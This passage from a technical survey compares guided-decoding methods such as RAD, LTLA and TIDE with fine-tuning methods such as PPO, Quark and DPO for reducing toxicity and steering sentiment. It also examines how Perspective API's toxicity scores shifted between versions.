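RAD's low perplexity doesn't come only from its reward model. RAD draws from the 20 likeliest tokens, and this alone makes text more predictable. According to Deng and Raffel, the earlier experiments used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, which can admit hundreds of tokens when the base model is uncertain. (Rectification is an exception, since Cao and colleagues used top-k sampling.)

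RAD's own results show how much the truncation affects perplexity. At β = 10, where steering is weak, raising the candidate limit k from 20 to 50 increases perplexity by about a third, from 12.54 to 16.86, while average maximum toxicity stays almost the same (0.265 and 0.267).

The unguided model's perplexity of 11.31 is also a doubtful baseline for the older guides. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, list the same perplexities for PPLM, GeDi and DExperts but give 25.57 for unguided GPT-2 Large. DExperts nearly triples perplexity relative to 11.31 but raises it by 27% relative to 25.57. Different sampling settings could explain the discrepancy, though neither paper discusses it.

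RAD still performs better when the comparison is less favourable to it. With k = 50 and β = 300, its perplexity of 32.84 is close to that of DExperts, but its average maximum toxicity is about half as high (0.099 against 0.201). A limit of 50 tokens may still restrict sampling more than a nucleus does, so this comparison doesn't completely remove the confound.

Troshin and colleagues removed the difference in sampling by running DExperts with top-k sampling too. Distilled RAD-Q still had the better trade-off on 1,000 random prompts. They didn't include RAD-V in this comparison, but it was at least as good as distilled RAD-Q on the full toxicity test, so it would probably have beaten DExperts too.

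*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) reports an independent rerun using GPT-2 Large on 1,199 especially provocative prompts, with three continuations per prompt and a temperature of 0.1. The program divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax. At 0.1, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 20, 10 and 0, so the model almost always picks the most likely token.

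| Guide | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 | 0.120 | 5.50 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 | 0.046 | 7.21 |

RAD beats GeDi on all three measures at both settings. The result for DExperts is harder to interpret because DExperts barely changed the text at its default strength, and Saglam and Kalogerias tried several strengths for RAD but not for DExperts.

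### LLaMA and the wrong tokeniser

Deng and Raffel also used their GPT-2 Small reward model to steer LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. For the largest, β = 100 lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.337 to 0.232, a reduction of 31%. The same β reduced it by 61% on GPT-2 Large. Raising β to 500 lowered the 65-billion-parameter model's toxicity to 0.133, but perplexity rose from 10.4 to 28.6 and Dist-2 fell from 0.80 to 0.70.

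Deng and Raffel suspect the cause is a mismatch between the two models' tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. If "idi" is one of LLaMA's candidate tokens, the reward model has to score it before it is clear whether the word will be "idiot" or "idiom". Model size isn't the main reason, because the 7-billion-parameter model responded only slightly better.

By 2025, Troshin and colleagues had trained a RAD-V reward model from TinyLLaMA, which uses the same tokeniser as the LLaMA-2 models they steered. All figures in this table are for β = 100 and k = 20:

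| Base model | Reward model | Same tokeniser | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 Small | Yes | 0.148 | 0.005 |
| LLaMA 7B | GPT-2 Small | No | 0.221 | 0.072 |
| LLaMA 65B | GPT-2 Small | No | 0.232 | 0.081 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | TinyLLaMA | Yes | 0.123 | 0.004 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | TinyLLaMA | Yes | 0.128 | 0.004 |

The effect on LLaMA was no longer weak. Part of the improvement reflects stronger steering, since perplexity also rose more. LLaMA-2 7B's perplexity was 27% higher at β = 100 than at β = 10. The mismatched guide caused a similar rise on LLaMA 7B between β = 20 and β = 200, but toxicity was still 0.185 at β = 200.

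This supports the tokeniser explanation but doesn't prove it, because TinyLLaMA has about nine times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, and the base models differ too. A clean test would be to train two reward models of equal size that differ only in their tokeniser.

Saglam and Kalogerias later also found RAD less effective on another model family. With β = 100, a temperature of 1.0 and 25 continuations, RAD lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.912 to 0.366 on GPT-2 Large, but only from 0.589 to 0.481 on Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model. They chose methods that needed no retraining, so RAD's reward model presumably still used GPT-2's tokens.

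### Calculating the future with a hidden Markov model

RAD and FUDGE learn from examples how texts with a given prefix tend to end, while TRACE, a method from 2025, calculates this with a hidden Markov model. Such a model represents a text as a sequence of hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the next token and the next state. It generates much worse text than GPT-2, but its future depends only on the current state, so a program can add up all possible continuations one step at a time.

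Yidou-Weng and colleagues describe how this works for toxicity. The hidden Markov model first learns to imitate the base model's text. A simple classifier then assigns each token $v$ a factor $w(v)$, and the product of a text's factors estimates the probability that it is non-toxic. Let $B_t(z)$ be the expected product over all tokens after position $t$ if the model is in state $z$. After the last token it is 1, and before that

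$$B_t(z) = \sum_{z'} q(z' \mid z) \left(\sum_v q(v \mid z')\, w(v)\right) B_{t+1}(z')$$

where $q$ stands for the hidden Markov model's probabilities.

Suppose there are two states, calm and hostile, and the model stays in its current state 90% of the time. The average factor of a token is 1 in the calm state and 0.5 in the hostile state. With one token left, the expected product is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 from the calm state and 0.55 from the hostile state. With two tokens left, it is 0.88 from the calm state and 0.34 from the hostile state. Looking 20 tokens ahead takes only 20 such steps.

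During generation, the program estimates the probability of each state after each candidate token and averages $B$ over the states, weighted by these probabilities. If a friendly word leaves a 95% chance of the calm state and an insult leaves 20%, their averages with two tokens to go are 0.86 and 0.45. The program multiplies each candidate's base probability by its average and by its own factor $w(v)$. FUDGE uses Bayes' rule in the same way, but it gets the probability from a classifier trained on prefixes instead of calculating it. Controlling a different attribute requires a new set of factors but not a new hidden Markov model.

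The sum is exact for the hidden Markov model but only approximate for GPT-2. The approximation accounts poorly for the prefix. After "they fired the coach after just one", a good model should predict "season" or "game", but Yidou-Weng and colleagues found that replacing "coach" with "employee" barely changed the hidden Markov model's predictions.

Their own method, LTLA (Learning to Look Ahead), therefore lets GPT-2 read the prefix. A single added layer turns GPT-2's internal vector into probabilities for the hidden states, and the hidden Markov model looks ahead from there. GPT-2 computes this vector anyway, so generation takes only 14% longer. These are the results on GPT-2 Large:

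| Guide | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 |
| TRACE | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.81 |

LTLA predicts continuations better than an ordinary hidden Markov model, with a perplexity 10% to 15% lower, but this reduced toxicity only a little. The classifier may limit the improvement, because it gives a word the same factor in every context and so can't recognise abuse built from harmless words. The state can also carry at most 12 bits about the prefix with 4,096 states, a typical number in these experiments.

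Yidou-Weng and colleagues didn't compare LTLA with RAD. LTLA's average maximum toxicity is close to RAD's 0.148 at β = 100, but its toxic rate is three times as high. Their comparison with older steering methods makes LTLA look better than it should, because they appear to combine scores from different versions of Perspective API. For example, they list DExperts' average maximum toxicity as 0.314, while Deng and Raffel's rescoring gave 0.201.

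### Changing the prompt's vectors

Saglam and Kalogerias leave the next-token probabilities alone and change the input instead. A language model first turns every token of the prompt into a vector, called its embedding. Their method, TIDE, adjusts these vectors until the resulting text passes a toxicity check:

1. Generate a continuation and score it with Perspective API. Stop if the score is below 0.5.
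2. Add small random noise to the embeddings, generate again and score the result. Do this for several noise samples (8 for GPT-2 Large).
3. Combine the noise samples, each weighted by how much it raised or lowered the score. This estimates the direction in which toxicity rises fastest.
4. Move the embeddings a fixed distance in the opposite direction and return to step 1.

If $X$ stands for the embeddings, $\Phi(X)$ for the toxicity of the resulting text and $U_i$ for the $i$-th of $N$ noise samples, the estimate in step 3 is

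$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i$$

where μ sets the size of the noise. The method needs no reward model and no gradients from the base model. The changes are so small that every altered vector still decodes to its original token.

On the 1,199 provocative prompts, at a temperature of 0.1, TIDE lowered GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity to 0.156 and its toxic rate to 0.003. RAD at β = 50 had nearly the same perplexity, but its average maximum toxicity was 0.209 and its toxic rate was 0.120. TIDE's low toxic rate follows almost directly from its stopping rule, because it retries until the text scores below 0.5 on the same scorer later used for evaluation.

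Saglam and Kalogerias also scored the texts with Detoxify, a classifier that TIDE hadn't optimised against. For GPT-2 Large, the gap between TIDE and RAD shrank from 0.053 to 0.007 (0.114 for TIDE and 0.121 for RAD). The scores were also close for Llama 3.1-8B, at 0.123 for TIDE and 0.127 for RAD. TIDE still did clearly better on Qwen3-4B, at 0.091 against 0.237, though the wrong tokeniser may have worsened RAD's score there.

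TIDE took 4.4 seconds per prompt on GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.6 for RAD. It needed 3.2 rounds on average, or roughly 29 generated texts. The paper does not compare this with generating 29 texts at a higher temperature and keeping the one with the lowest score, so it is unclear how much the search for a direction adds beyond having many attempts.

### Chat-tuned models

None of the RAD experiments above used a chat-tuned model, one trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Two of the other methods have results on such models, all from 2023 and 2024.

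*DSCD* (2025) tests self-constrained decoding, which compares predictions from different layers of the same model. The program looks for three layers:

- The "toxic" layer is the one whose internal vectors differ most between a safe and an unsafe answer.
- The "safety" layer's next-token probabilities differ most from those of the toxic layer.
- The "hallucination" layer's probabilities differ most from those of the final layer.

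The program adds the probabilities of the toxic and hallucination layers and subtracts those of the safety layer. It then divides each token's final-layer probability by the result and rescales. A token with a final-layer probability of 0.3 and a combined value of 0.6 has a ratio of 0.5. Another with 0.2 and 0.05 has a ratio of 4, so it becomes eight times as likely as the first. To keep the text plausible, the program considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. The published formula can fail because subtracting the safety layer can produce a negative number, and the next step takes a logarithm, which is undefined for negative numbers.

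The test measures how often a model gives a safe answer to a harmful request, so its results aren't comparable with the toxicity scores above. On average, safe answers rose from 57.5% to 65.9% for Llama-2-7b-chat and from 42.1% to 57.9% for Qwen2-7b-instruct. These averages combine five kinds of input, most of which wrap the request in an attack prompt. When the models received the harmful request without an attack prompt, safe answers fell from 90.5% to 88.2% for Llama and from 76.3% to 69.6% for Qwen.

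Yidou-Weng and colleagues tried LTLA on Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, which can describe images, by having it write 25 captions for each hateful meme in a set. LTLA lowered the average maximum toxicity from 0.249 to 0.188, while an instruction to avoid toxic language lowered it to 0.224. Perplexity rose from 2.36 to 3.56 with LTLA and to 2.46 with the instruction.

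## Comparison with fine-tuning

Deng and Raffel claim that RAD matches the best methods that retrain the base model. This is plausible for toxicity, although the scores come from different versions of Perspective API. For sentiment, RAD does worse than those methods at equal fluency, and much worse when the goal is a negative tone.

### Five ways to train a property into a model

The simplest method is to keep training the model on text that has the desired property. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan et al., 2020) studied this kind of extra training and called one form of it domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT). For detoxification, the extra text consists of documents with low toxicity scores. The model learns to predict them with the same loss as in its original training, so the extra training gives it no examples of what to avoid.

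Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) instead trained a new language model, CTRL, on texts that each begin with a control code, a label for the type of text. The user starts the prompt with the code for the kind of text they want. The output also takes on the other typical features of texts with that code. Given the prompt "Meanwhile the iron and lead" and a positive target, CTRL wrote about parts "in good condition" and about "ordering them", like a product review.

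Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. The language model generates texts, a reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of choices that led to higher scores than expected. A penalty for KL divergence from the original model keeps the model from producing nonsense that scores well.

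In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) turn the reward into a label:

1. Generate texts with the current model and score them.
2. Sort the texts by score into groups of equal size, and put a special token for its group in front of each text.
3. Train the model to predict the texts given these tokens, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original.
4. Generate new texts with the token for the best group, and repeat.

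After training, the user always supplies the best group's token. Quark also learns from bad text, but it labels that text with other tokens, which the user never supplies.

Direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) does not need a separate reward model or text generation during training. It learns from pairs of responses, and its loss is derived from the same distribution that PPO trains a model towards.

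### The distribution both families approximate

The optimal solution to training with a reward and a KL penalty is $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$. PPO approximates this distribution by changing the model's weights, while RAD approximates it token by token during decoding. If PPO reached its optimum and the guiding reward model computed the exact adjustment for every token, the two systems would generate each text with the same probability.

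DPO starts by solving the ideal distribution for the reward, as Rashid and colleagues set out:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta} \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^w \mid x)}{p(y^w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^l \mid x)}{p(y^l \mid x)}\right)$$

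Suppose β = 1 and training has doubled the probability of the winning response and halved that of the losing one. The two ratios then differ by a factor of 4, which implies an 80% chance that annotators prefer the winner.

A model's probability for a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the log-ratio for a whole response is a sum of log-ratios for its tokens. For the ideal distribution, each of these equals

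$$\log \frac{\pi^*(v \mid x)}{p(v \mid x)} = \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\beta r(y)} \mid x, v\right] - \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\beta r(y)} \mid x\right]$$

The first term on the right is the exact look-ahead term that RAD replaces with β times an average reward. The second is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice. An ideally fine-tuned model therefore behaves like the original model with a perfect guide. Its guidance also isn't limited to the top k tokens, since training can raise the probability of a token that the original model ranked 500th.

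DAPT and CTRL don't aim at this distribution. They have no reward and no penalty, and simply imitate a collection of texts.

### Toxicity scores from different years

All methods in this table start from GPT-2 Large, and RAD uses k = 20.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.384 | 0.257 | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| DAPT | 0.270 | 0.093 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
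| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 |
| RAD, β = 30 | 0.211 | 0.026 | 12.69 | 0.81 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.183 | 0.014 | 13.06 | 0.81 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.148 | 0.005 | 13.70 | 0.81 |

At its weakest setting (β = 10, average maximum toxicity 0.265), RAD does slightly better than DAPT. RAD at β = 100 has the lowest toxicity in the table, but Quark's text is more fluent. If we interpolate between RAD's settings, it would match Quark's average maximum toxicity at β ≈ 40, with a perplexity of about 12.9, only 0.4 above Quark's. RAD already has a lower toxic rate than Quark at β = 30. Taken at face value, these numbers support the claim of a match.

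The figures for PPO and Quark are older, however. Deng and Raffel rescored every other method in 2023 but copied these two from the 2022 Quark paper. They argue that both methods trained on Perspective API's scores, so training with a newer version of the API would have produced different models. That is a good reason to distrust a rescoring, but it means the table mixes scores from two versions of the API.

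A rough correction for the change in scorer favours fine-tuning. Between the 2021 and 2023 scores, average maximum toxicity fell by 27% for unguided GPT-2 Large and by 36% for DExperts. If the 2022 figures are on the older scale and would fall by similar proportions, Quark's 0.196 would become 0.13 to 0.14 and PPO's 0.218 would become 0.14 to 0.16. Quark would then have both lower toxicity and lower perplexity than RAD at β = 100. But text optimised against one version of a scorer may get low toxicity scores partly because of that version's errors, in which case its scores would fall less, or even rise, under another version. RAD had no such advantage because its reward model learned from human labels. It is therefore unclear from the available numbers which method is ahead.

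### Sentiment by direction

The sentiment comparison doesn't have this problem, because all methods face the same fixed classifier. The table gives positive rates in percent.

| Method | Negative prompts, steered positive | Neutral prompts, steered positive | Perplexity | Positive prompts, steered negative | Neutral prompts, steered negative | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 18.9 | 61.8 | 43.8 | 79.1 | 37.6 | 35.9 |
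| DAPT | 14.2 | 77.2 | 30.5 | 87.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 |
| PPO | 43.1 | 94.1 | 15.2 | 32.2 | 3.7 | 15.5 |
| Quark | 46.6 | 95.0 | 14.5 | 27.5 | 2.8 | 14.7 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 20 | 35.2 | 92.7 | 14.6 | 57.2 | 10.5 | 15.4 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 40 | 48.4 | 95.7 | 19.2 | 47.0 | 6.8 | 20.3 |
| RAD, k = 50, β = 60 | 63.6 | 97.0 | 39.2 | 28.8 | 4.5 | 40.1 |

At a perplexity of about 14.5, 47% of Quark's continuations of negative prompts are positive, compared with 35% of RAD's. RAD reaches 48% at a perplexity of 19. It can reach 64%, higher than either PPO or Quark, but only at a perplexity of 39. The paper reports only one setting each for Quark and PPO, so it is unclear how much stronger training could have raised their percentages.

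Quark is clearly better than RAD at steering text towards negative sentiment. When the prompts are positive, 27.5% of Quark's continuations are still positive, compared with 57% of RAD's at similar fluency. RAD's strongest setting doesn't quite match Quark's rate, and its perplexity is almost three times as high. RAD's top-k limit probably explains part of this gap.

PPO and Quark also trained on scores from the classifier later used to evaluate them, so some of their lead may be specific to that classifier. RAD had a weaker link to it through its reward model, which learned from the same film-review sentences as the classifier. But training on the classifier's scores should help with steering towards both positive and negative text, so it can't easily explain why the lead is so much wider for negative text.

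DAPT does well only on neutral prompts, where it makes 77% of continuations positive. When the prompt leads towards negative text, the figure falls to 14%. DAPT's extra training used only positive examples, so the model may have learned to write positive text by default but not to steer a negative prompt towards a positive ending. DExperts had the same difficulty when it used only one of its two paired models.

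The claim that steering "matches" fine-tuning is therefore fair for toxicity, given the uncertainty about the scorer. For sentiment, it holds only when steering towards positive text, and only if the user accepts less fluent output.

### PARGS and FaRMA against PPO and DPO

Tests on human preferences give a closer comparison, because one team trained both the guides and the fine-tuned models. The table shows average rewards from a separate reward model. The first three rows come from Rashid and colleagues' 2024 paper and the last three from their 2025 paper. Scores are comparable only within a row.

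| Task and base model | No steering | Guide | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, GPT-2 Large | −0.11 | 2.36 (PARGS) | 0.81 | 2.41 |
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | −1.42 | −0.88 (PARGS) | −0.79 | Not tested |
| UltraFeedback, Zephyr 7B | −0.18 | 0.21 (PARGS) | −0.57 | Not tested |
| Summaries, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.98 | 2.05 (FaRMA) | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B | 1.18 | 1.80 (FaRMA) | 1.73 | 1.92 |
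| UltraFeedback, Zephyr 7B | −1.62 | −1.20 (FaRMA) | −1.22 | Not tested |

UltraFeedback is a collection of varied instructions with rated responses. Given standard errors of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, the guides perform about as well as PPO wherever results for both are reported, and FaRMA performs about as well as DPO on all three tasks.

PARGS's wins over DPO are less informative. On UltraFeedback, the DPO model earned a lower reward than the untrained model, so something about the training or the scoring didn't suit DPO. On summaries, DPO fell far behind PPO in 2024 but matched it in 2025 with a different base model. A well-tuned DPO model might have beaten PARGS.

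Methods with similar average rewards can also differ in quality. On the 2024 dialogue task, PARGS and DPO had nearly the same reward, but GPT-4 preferred PARGS's response in 27% of pairs and DPO's in 59%, with 14% tied. On summaries, GPT-4 preferred PARGS to PPO in 56% of pairs, close to an even split.

Fine-tuning made responses somewhat less varied in the 2025 dialogue test. The overlap between responses to the same prompt was 0.29 for the original model, 0.34 after DPO and 0.42 after PPO, compared with 0.24 for FaRMA. On summaries, the overlap was close to 0.2 for all four.

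Extra computation during generation can raise rewards above those of the fine-tuned models. When Rashid and colleagues raised the minimum reward for each stretch of text, CARDS reached 2.60 on the summaries and 2.81 on the dialogues. It took 78 minutes to produce 100 summaries, compared with two minutes for the fine-tuned models. The reward is also an unreliable sign of quality. In one published sample, CARDS answered a question about how to be morally good with a passage about an HIV protein.

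### A fine-tuned model as its own guide

A fine-tuned model amounts to the original model plus an implicit guide, which we can extract by subtracting the original model's log-probabilities from the fine-tuned model's. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) uses this difference as a reward for each token.

Their reason is that even an ideally trained model's probabilities still depend on the original model's. Suppose one response has a reward 0.2 higher than another and β = 10. Training then multiplies the better response's odds over the other by 7.4. If the worse response was 20 times more likely under the original model, it is still 2.7 times more likely under the trained one. Choosing by the log-ratio alone removes the effect of the original model's probabilities.

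The log-ratio is unreliable for rare tokens, because a tiny change in a tiny probability can produce a large ratio. The program therefore considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the fine-tuned model's top probability. In this invented example, other tokens share the remaining probability:

| Token | Before DPO | After DPO | Ratio | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | Yes |
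| B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.75 | Yes |
| C | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.00 | No |

Always taking the fine-tuned model's likeliest token would give A. Alignment-aware decoding takes B, the allowed token whose probability rose by the largest factor.

On OLMo 2 7B, an open model that its developers had already trained with DPO, this raised the average reward from 3.27 to 3.84, compared with 1.51 before DPO. GPT-4 Turbo rated the new responses better than those of ordinary DPO decoding in 71.5% of comparisons. In a human study with a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, raters preferred them in 58.7% of comparisons. That study collected 502 judgments across four baselines. If each baseline received an equal share, about 125 judgments concerned DPO, and the result is only about two standard errors above 50%.

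The strength of fine-tuning can also be adjusted after training by multiplying the log-ratio by a number and adding the result to the original model's logits. A multiplier of 0 gives the original model and 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Berdoz and colleagues also tested this method, called emulated fine-tuning, and found that a multiplier of 4 worked best. On OLMo 2 7B it reached a reward of 3.50, between ordinary DPO and their own method. Emulated fine-tuning and their method both run two full-size models for every token, which doubles the computation, whereas RAD can use a guide much smaller than the base model.

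Alignment-aware decoding gave mixed results with PPO-trained models. PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory, so the log-ratio should work for both. Berdoz and colleagues explain the difference from DPO by noting that PPO optimises the model directly against an external reward model. The difference also suggests that at least one of the two training methods ends some distance from the shared optimum.

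### One idea during generation and in the weights

RAD and Quark differ in their training data, reward and judge, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of changing weights. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply one idea both with and without changing weights. They look for the attention heads responsible for toxic output. An attention head is a component of a transformer layer that passes information between tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter model has about a thousand.

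The method selects the heads with the highest scores for necessity and sufficiency. Each score estimates how likely it is that the text would be toxic with a certain signal in the head and harmless without it. The generation-time version adds to each selected head's output a fixed vector that points from the average for toxic sentences to the average for harmless paraphrases. A local variant computes this vector from the examples most similar to the current prompt. The fine-tuning version changes the selected heads' weights to raise their scores further, with a KL penalty to preserve fluency.

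These are the results for LLaMA 3 8B on prompts derived from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about social groups:

| Version | Heads | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | None | 0.250 | 13.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 18 | 0.220 | 12.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 36 | 0.231 | 13.6 |
| Shift during generation | 18 | 0.238 | 12.9 |
| Shift during generation | 36 | 0.183 | 13.0 |
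| Local shift during generation | 36 | 0.173 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuning and shift | 36 | 0.169 | 13.0 |

With 36 heads, the shift works much better than fine-tuning, and combining the two works slightly better still. With 18 heads, fine-tuning works better. The toxicity scores are averages from Detoxify, so they aren't comparable with RAD's.

The benefit of fine-tuning alone is uncertain. It lowered toxicity by 0.03 at most, less than the spread of 0.034 that Wang and colleagues report for the unchanged model. Its objective also does not reward harmless output. Raising the scores concentrates the signal for toxicity in a few heads, which should make a later shift more effective but needn't reduce toxicity by itself. The comparison favours intervening during generation, but the fine-tuning it tests is much less direct than PPO or Quark.

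Too strong a shift can also make the text less fluent. On another dataset, applying the shift to 72 heads at double strength cut toxicity from 0.475 to 0.011, but perplexity more than doubled and a fluency rating fell from 1.47 to 0.45 out of 2.

### Rewriting the training text

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, use guided decoding to produce less toxic text for fine-tuning. They instruct a language model to rewrite each toxic passage harmlessly. During decoding, the method lowers the logits of tokens that an anti-expert, a small model trained on hate speech, favours more strongly than the rewriting model does. The more the two models' predictions differ, the more tokens the method suppresses and the further it lowers their logits. The method generates several versions at different temperatures and keeps the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similarity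 to the original.

Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on the rewritten passages lowered its toxic rate from 0.42 to 0.18 and its average maximum toxicity from 0.43 to 0.20. The test used the same number and length of continuations as RAD's experiments, but it used ToxiGen prompts and measured toxicity with Detoxify. Detoxify was also used to help select the rewritten passages, which may have improved the scores.

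Shao and colleagues present this as removing toxicity at its source, but their models had already learned from unfiltered web text before training on the rewritten passages. The experiment is therefore closer to DAPT with better data than to a test of clean pretraining. The method's practical advantage is that the guide runs only during data preparation, so the resulting model generates text at normal speed.

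Berdoz and colleagues found a similar use for their method. They trained a model on a tenth of a preference dataset, generated preferred responses with alignment-aware decoding, and used ordinary samples as the rejected ones. Repeated DPO training on these pairs brought the model close to one trained on the full dataset.

### What training leaves inside the model

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without removing what it has learned. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Medium with DPO to avoid toxic text and examined its weights. Before training, they had found vectors in its feed-forward layers that promote toxic words. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged but shifted the model's internal activations so that they triggered the vectors less often. Lee and colleagues restored the toxic behaviour by making a few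 of the vectors easier to trigger.

Guided decoding also leaves the model able to produce toxic text, so toxic outputs return as soon as an operator turns off the guide. This matters most when a developer publishes the weights. A fine-tuned model keeps its training wherever it runs, until someone deliberately undoes it, while RAD protects only users whose operator runs the guide.

Fine-tuning can affect text unrelated to the target. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that detoxification by fine-tuning may suppress harmless language, particularly language used by minorities. A reward model trained on biased labels could also suppress this language, but an operator can switch it off for tasks that don't need it. Deng and Raffel didn't test whether fine-tuning with PPO or Quark made GPT-2 worse at other tasks, so their results don't show how large this advantage is.

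### Training cost, access and reuse

Training a reward model can take more processor time than fine-tuning the language model. FaRMA's reward model for summaries was as large as the base model and took 280 GPU-minutes to train (70 minutes on four GPUs), while DPO took 150 minutes on one GPU of the same type. FaRMA also took more processor time on the other two tasks. The DPO runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and the published settings list no similar method for the reward model. Rashid and colleagues note that DPO has to keep one extra model in memory during training and PPO two, while training a reward model requires none.

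Guidance saves computation compared with fine-tuning when a small guide steers a large base model. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as a forward pass, so by Deng and Raffel's operation counts, fine-tuning LLaMA 65B takes 387 billion operations per token. Their GPT-2 Small guide adds 3.4 billion per generated token. If the guide and the base model are each trained on 100 million tokens, guidance takes less computation in total until the system has generated about 11 billion tokens. With GPT-2 Large as the base model, the break-even point is about 110 million tokens. With a guide the size of TinyLLaMA, the break-even point for LLaMA 65B would be about 0.9 billion tokens for RAD-V and about 17 billion for RAD-Q. PPO and Quark also generate text during training, which raises the break-even point further.

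The choice between fine-tuning and steering may depend on access to the model before it depends on cost. Fine-tuning requires the weights, or a provider that will train them for the customer. RAD needs only the top k logits and a shared tokeniser. Alignment-aware decoding needs next-token probabilities from the model before and after DPO, and CausalDetox needs access to the attention heads.

Using the log-ratio partly avoids the need to fine-tune each base model separately. In emulated fine-tuning, a small model and its fine-tuned copy can supply the token rewards for a larger, untuned model. The operator can then change the steering strength for each request, as with β in RAD. Quark and PPO fix the strength of their KL penalty during training, so a user who finds the resulting model too cautious has to train again or mix in the original model's logits.

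## What the toxicity and sentiment scores measure

Nearly all the figures on how well guides work come from two classifiers, Perspective API for toxicity and a DistilBERT model for sentiment. Their scores can differ from a reader's judgement. Perspective's scores for the same text have also changed over the years, and Jigsaw is about to shut the service down.

### How Perspective API scores a text

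Perspective API runs a neural network that Jigsaw trained on labelled text. It returns a toxicity score and separate scores for attributes such as threats and insults. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions for annotators required only one of these two conditions. The network therefore learned a broader category than the definition describes.

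Jigsaw also normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Even if a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean a lower chance where toxic texts are rarer. If only 2% of texts are toxic, odds of 9 to 1 become 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18 to 1, a probability of 16%. The 0.5 threshold used to calculate the toxic rate is therefore a convention.

In the standard test, the program sends Perspective only the continuation, not the prompt. The word "her" is threatening after "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", but Perspective scores it without that opening. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each input, which makes no difference for 20-token continuations but would for longer texts.

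### The same texts scored in different years

Jigsaw retrained the network repeatedly without letting users choose a version, and said it couldn't announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts. In Gehman and colleagues' collection, 21,744 prompts scored as toxic in 2020, but only 11,676 did in February 2023, a fall of 46% (the paper reports 49%).

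Many of these changes corrected errors. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" dropped from 0.84 to 0.11. Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic, and the largest increases were for prompts with slurs or swearwords that the old version had missed. Only about 30 of the 10,000 prompts in the standard test, which were all non-toxic by the 2020 scores, would therefore count as toxic under the 2023 version.

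The continuations' scores changed much more. The older values below come from the table where Yidou-Weng and colleagues compare their method with earlier ones, and the newer values come from Deng and Raffel. The perplexities in the two papers match to two decimals, so the texts are almost certainly the same.

| Guide | Perplexity in both papers | Average maximum toxicity, older scoring | Average maximum toxicity, 2023 | Change |
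|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 32.58 | 0.520 | 0.376 | −28% |
| GeDi | 60.03 | 0.363 | 0.242 | −33% |
| DExperts | 32.41 | 0.314 | 0.201 | −36% |

The toxic rate changed even more because it depends on a threshold. GeDi's fell from 0.217 to 0.055.

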